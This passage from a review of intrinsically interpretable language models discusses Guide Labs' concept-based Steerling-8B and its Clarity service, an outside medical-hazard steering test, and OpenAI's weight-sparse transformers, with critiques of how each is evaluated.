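| Functional transparency | Calculations with a clear mathematical meaning, such as separate curves | Less flexible models and less efficient training |
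| Concept alignment | Internal scores that correspond to named concepts | Extra labels, or limits on what the model can represent |
| Separate representations | Distinct parts for distinct factors, such as the different senses of a word | Separation is hard to enforce without many labels or a loss of flexibility |
| Modules | Which specialised parts of the model processed an input | Training must also coordinate the modules |
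| Sparsity | Small groups of active connections | Difficult training and possibly weaker performance |

The survey counts a model as intrinsically interpretable if changing its readable parts directly changes the output. ProtoPNet would pass this test, although people do poorly with its explanations. The survey also reports that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate sizes. Researchers usually evaluate the designs with proxies such as sparsity, which do not reliably show whether people understand a model.

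### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

In February 2026, Guide Labs released a concept-based language model with eight billion parameters. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, concepts and training data.

The model has 33,732 named concepts, which cover topics such as wildlife as well as features such as tone. It also has about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that it learned without labels. The score for each possible token is a sum:

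*score = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder*

In an invented example, the score for "lion" is 10, with 3 points from "wildlife", 1 from "Africa", 5 from discovered concepts and 1 from the remainder. A user can see exactly how much each concept contributed. But, as in an ordinary concept bottleneck, a large network that nobody can read determines how active each concept is.

The sum is exact partly because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave unexplained, so it would still add up if the concepts explained almost nothing. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, acknowledges this risk, and the training discourages the model from relying on the remainder. According to the report, concepts account for 87.6% of the score on average. Guide Labs also found that removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

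That percentage combines named and discovered concepts. In the "lion" example, all concepts together account for 90% of the score, but named concepts account for only 40%. Someone has to study a discovered concept after training to find out what it means, much as they would study part of a black box. Named concepts can mislead too. According to the report, leakage could cause a "sports" concept to also carry information about gender.

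Guide Labs' strongest evidence concerns the overhead of building concepts into the model. The concept parts make up about 4% of the model's parameters, and would make up less than 1% of a much larger model's. On average, the model scores within about 10% of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without concepts. It found that this overhead did not grow with scale, while four measures of interpretability improved.

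None of these four measures tests users. In the one that comes closest, an AI judge rates how well the words that a concept makes more likely match the concept's name. The eight-billion-parameter model scored 3.77 out of 5. A curve fitted to smaller models of the same type levels off at 3.92, but the uncertainty range extends to 5, so it isn't clear how much a larger model would improve the score.

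Guide Labs showed nine participants lists of words that were typical of texts labelled with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, participants judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. Eight participants then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts. AI-written names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and at most 2.72 for names of related but different concepts.

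This suggests that the names generally describe the texts they were derived from. But participants did not use the concepts to predict the model's output, explain it or find mistakes. The report also states that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

### What users see in Clarity

In June 2026, Guide Labs used an invitation-only chat service called Clarity to offer a version of the model trained to follow instructions. Plant and Guo (2026) explain in *Introducing Clarity* that users can select part of an answer to see which concepts contributed to it and which passages in the training data are most similar. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept and compare the results. For example, strengthening "Marine Sea Life" adds fish to an answer about African animals.

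Users could easily misunderstand what the training passages show. The February announcement describes them as the data that "drove the output", but the technical report claims only that the system finds similar text, not that this text influenced the answer. A user who sees a reliable source beside a statement might wrongly conclude that the model learned the statement from it.

Plant and Guo also show the model describing a computer scientist in male terms. When they suppress the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description becomes gender-neutral, and they say this increases confidence in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. But changing the wording of one description doesn't show that the model would treat male and female applicants equally. No published study appears to test whether Clarity's users understand the model better or catch more of its errors.

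### Correcting missed medical emergencies

A test by outside researchers casts doubt on how well the concepts work as controls. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the February model on 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model detected 51 of the hazards.

The researchers then tried to correct the model's mistakes on the doctor-written cases, where it had detected 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, a program changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard. The best fixed setting, which switched these concepts off, corrected 17 of the missed hazards but caused 25 new misses. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and caused 29 new misses. The difference was not significant (p = 0.84).

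The test may understate what the design can do. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* notes that the February model was a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. A program also judged its answers by searching for keywords, such as those indicating an emergency. The concepts, which Basu and colleagues describe as medical, come from a general library.

A post-hoc method worked better on an ordinary model that had been trained to follow instructions. It corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost only 4 of 65 correct detections. The two models differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that post-hoc methods are better in general. But even when a model uses named concepts in its computation, changing them may not fix an error.

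### Removing most of the connections

OpenAI has tried to make a language model's computation easier to follow without choosing concepts in advance. A model's weights set how strongly its parts affect one another, and in an ordinary, "dense" model, nearly every part affects many others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, which leaves far fewer connections to trace.

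To find out how a model performs a simple task, the researchers removed parts until only those needed for the task remained. They call the remaining parts a circuit. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance fell sharply, which is good evidence that the circuit performs the task. Researchers still have to find each circuit after training, so this is another case where a model's design allows a better post-hoc explanation.

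Sparse models are inefficient on current hardware and hard to scale, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* notes that they give up some capability. OpenAI's researchers partly address this by training a sparse model together with an existing dense one and adding "bridges" that translate between their internal representations. People could then study the sparse model as a surrogate for the dense one, but what they learned about the dense model would be only as reliable as the translation.

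*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. In Lipton's terms, this makes sparse models more decomposable but not necessarily simulatable, because a person who understands many weights separately may still be unable to predict the weights' combined effect.

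No published experiment appears to test whether people who have studied a circuit can predict the model's output or notice its mistakes.
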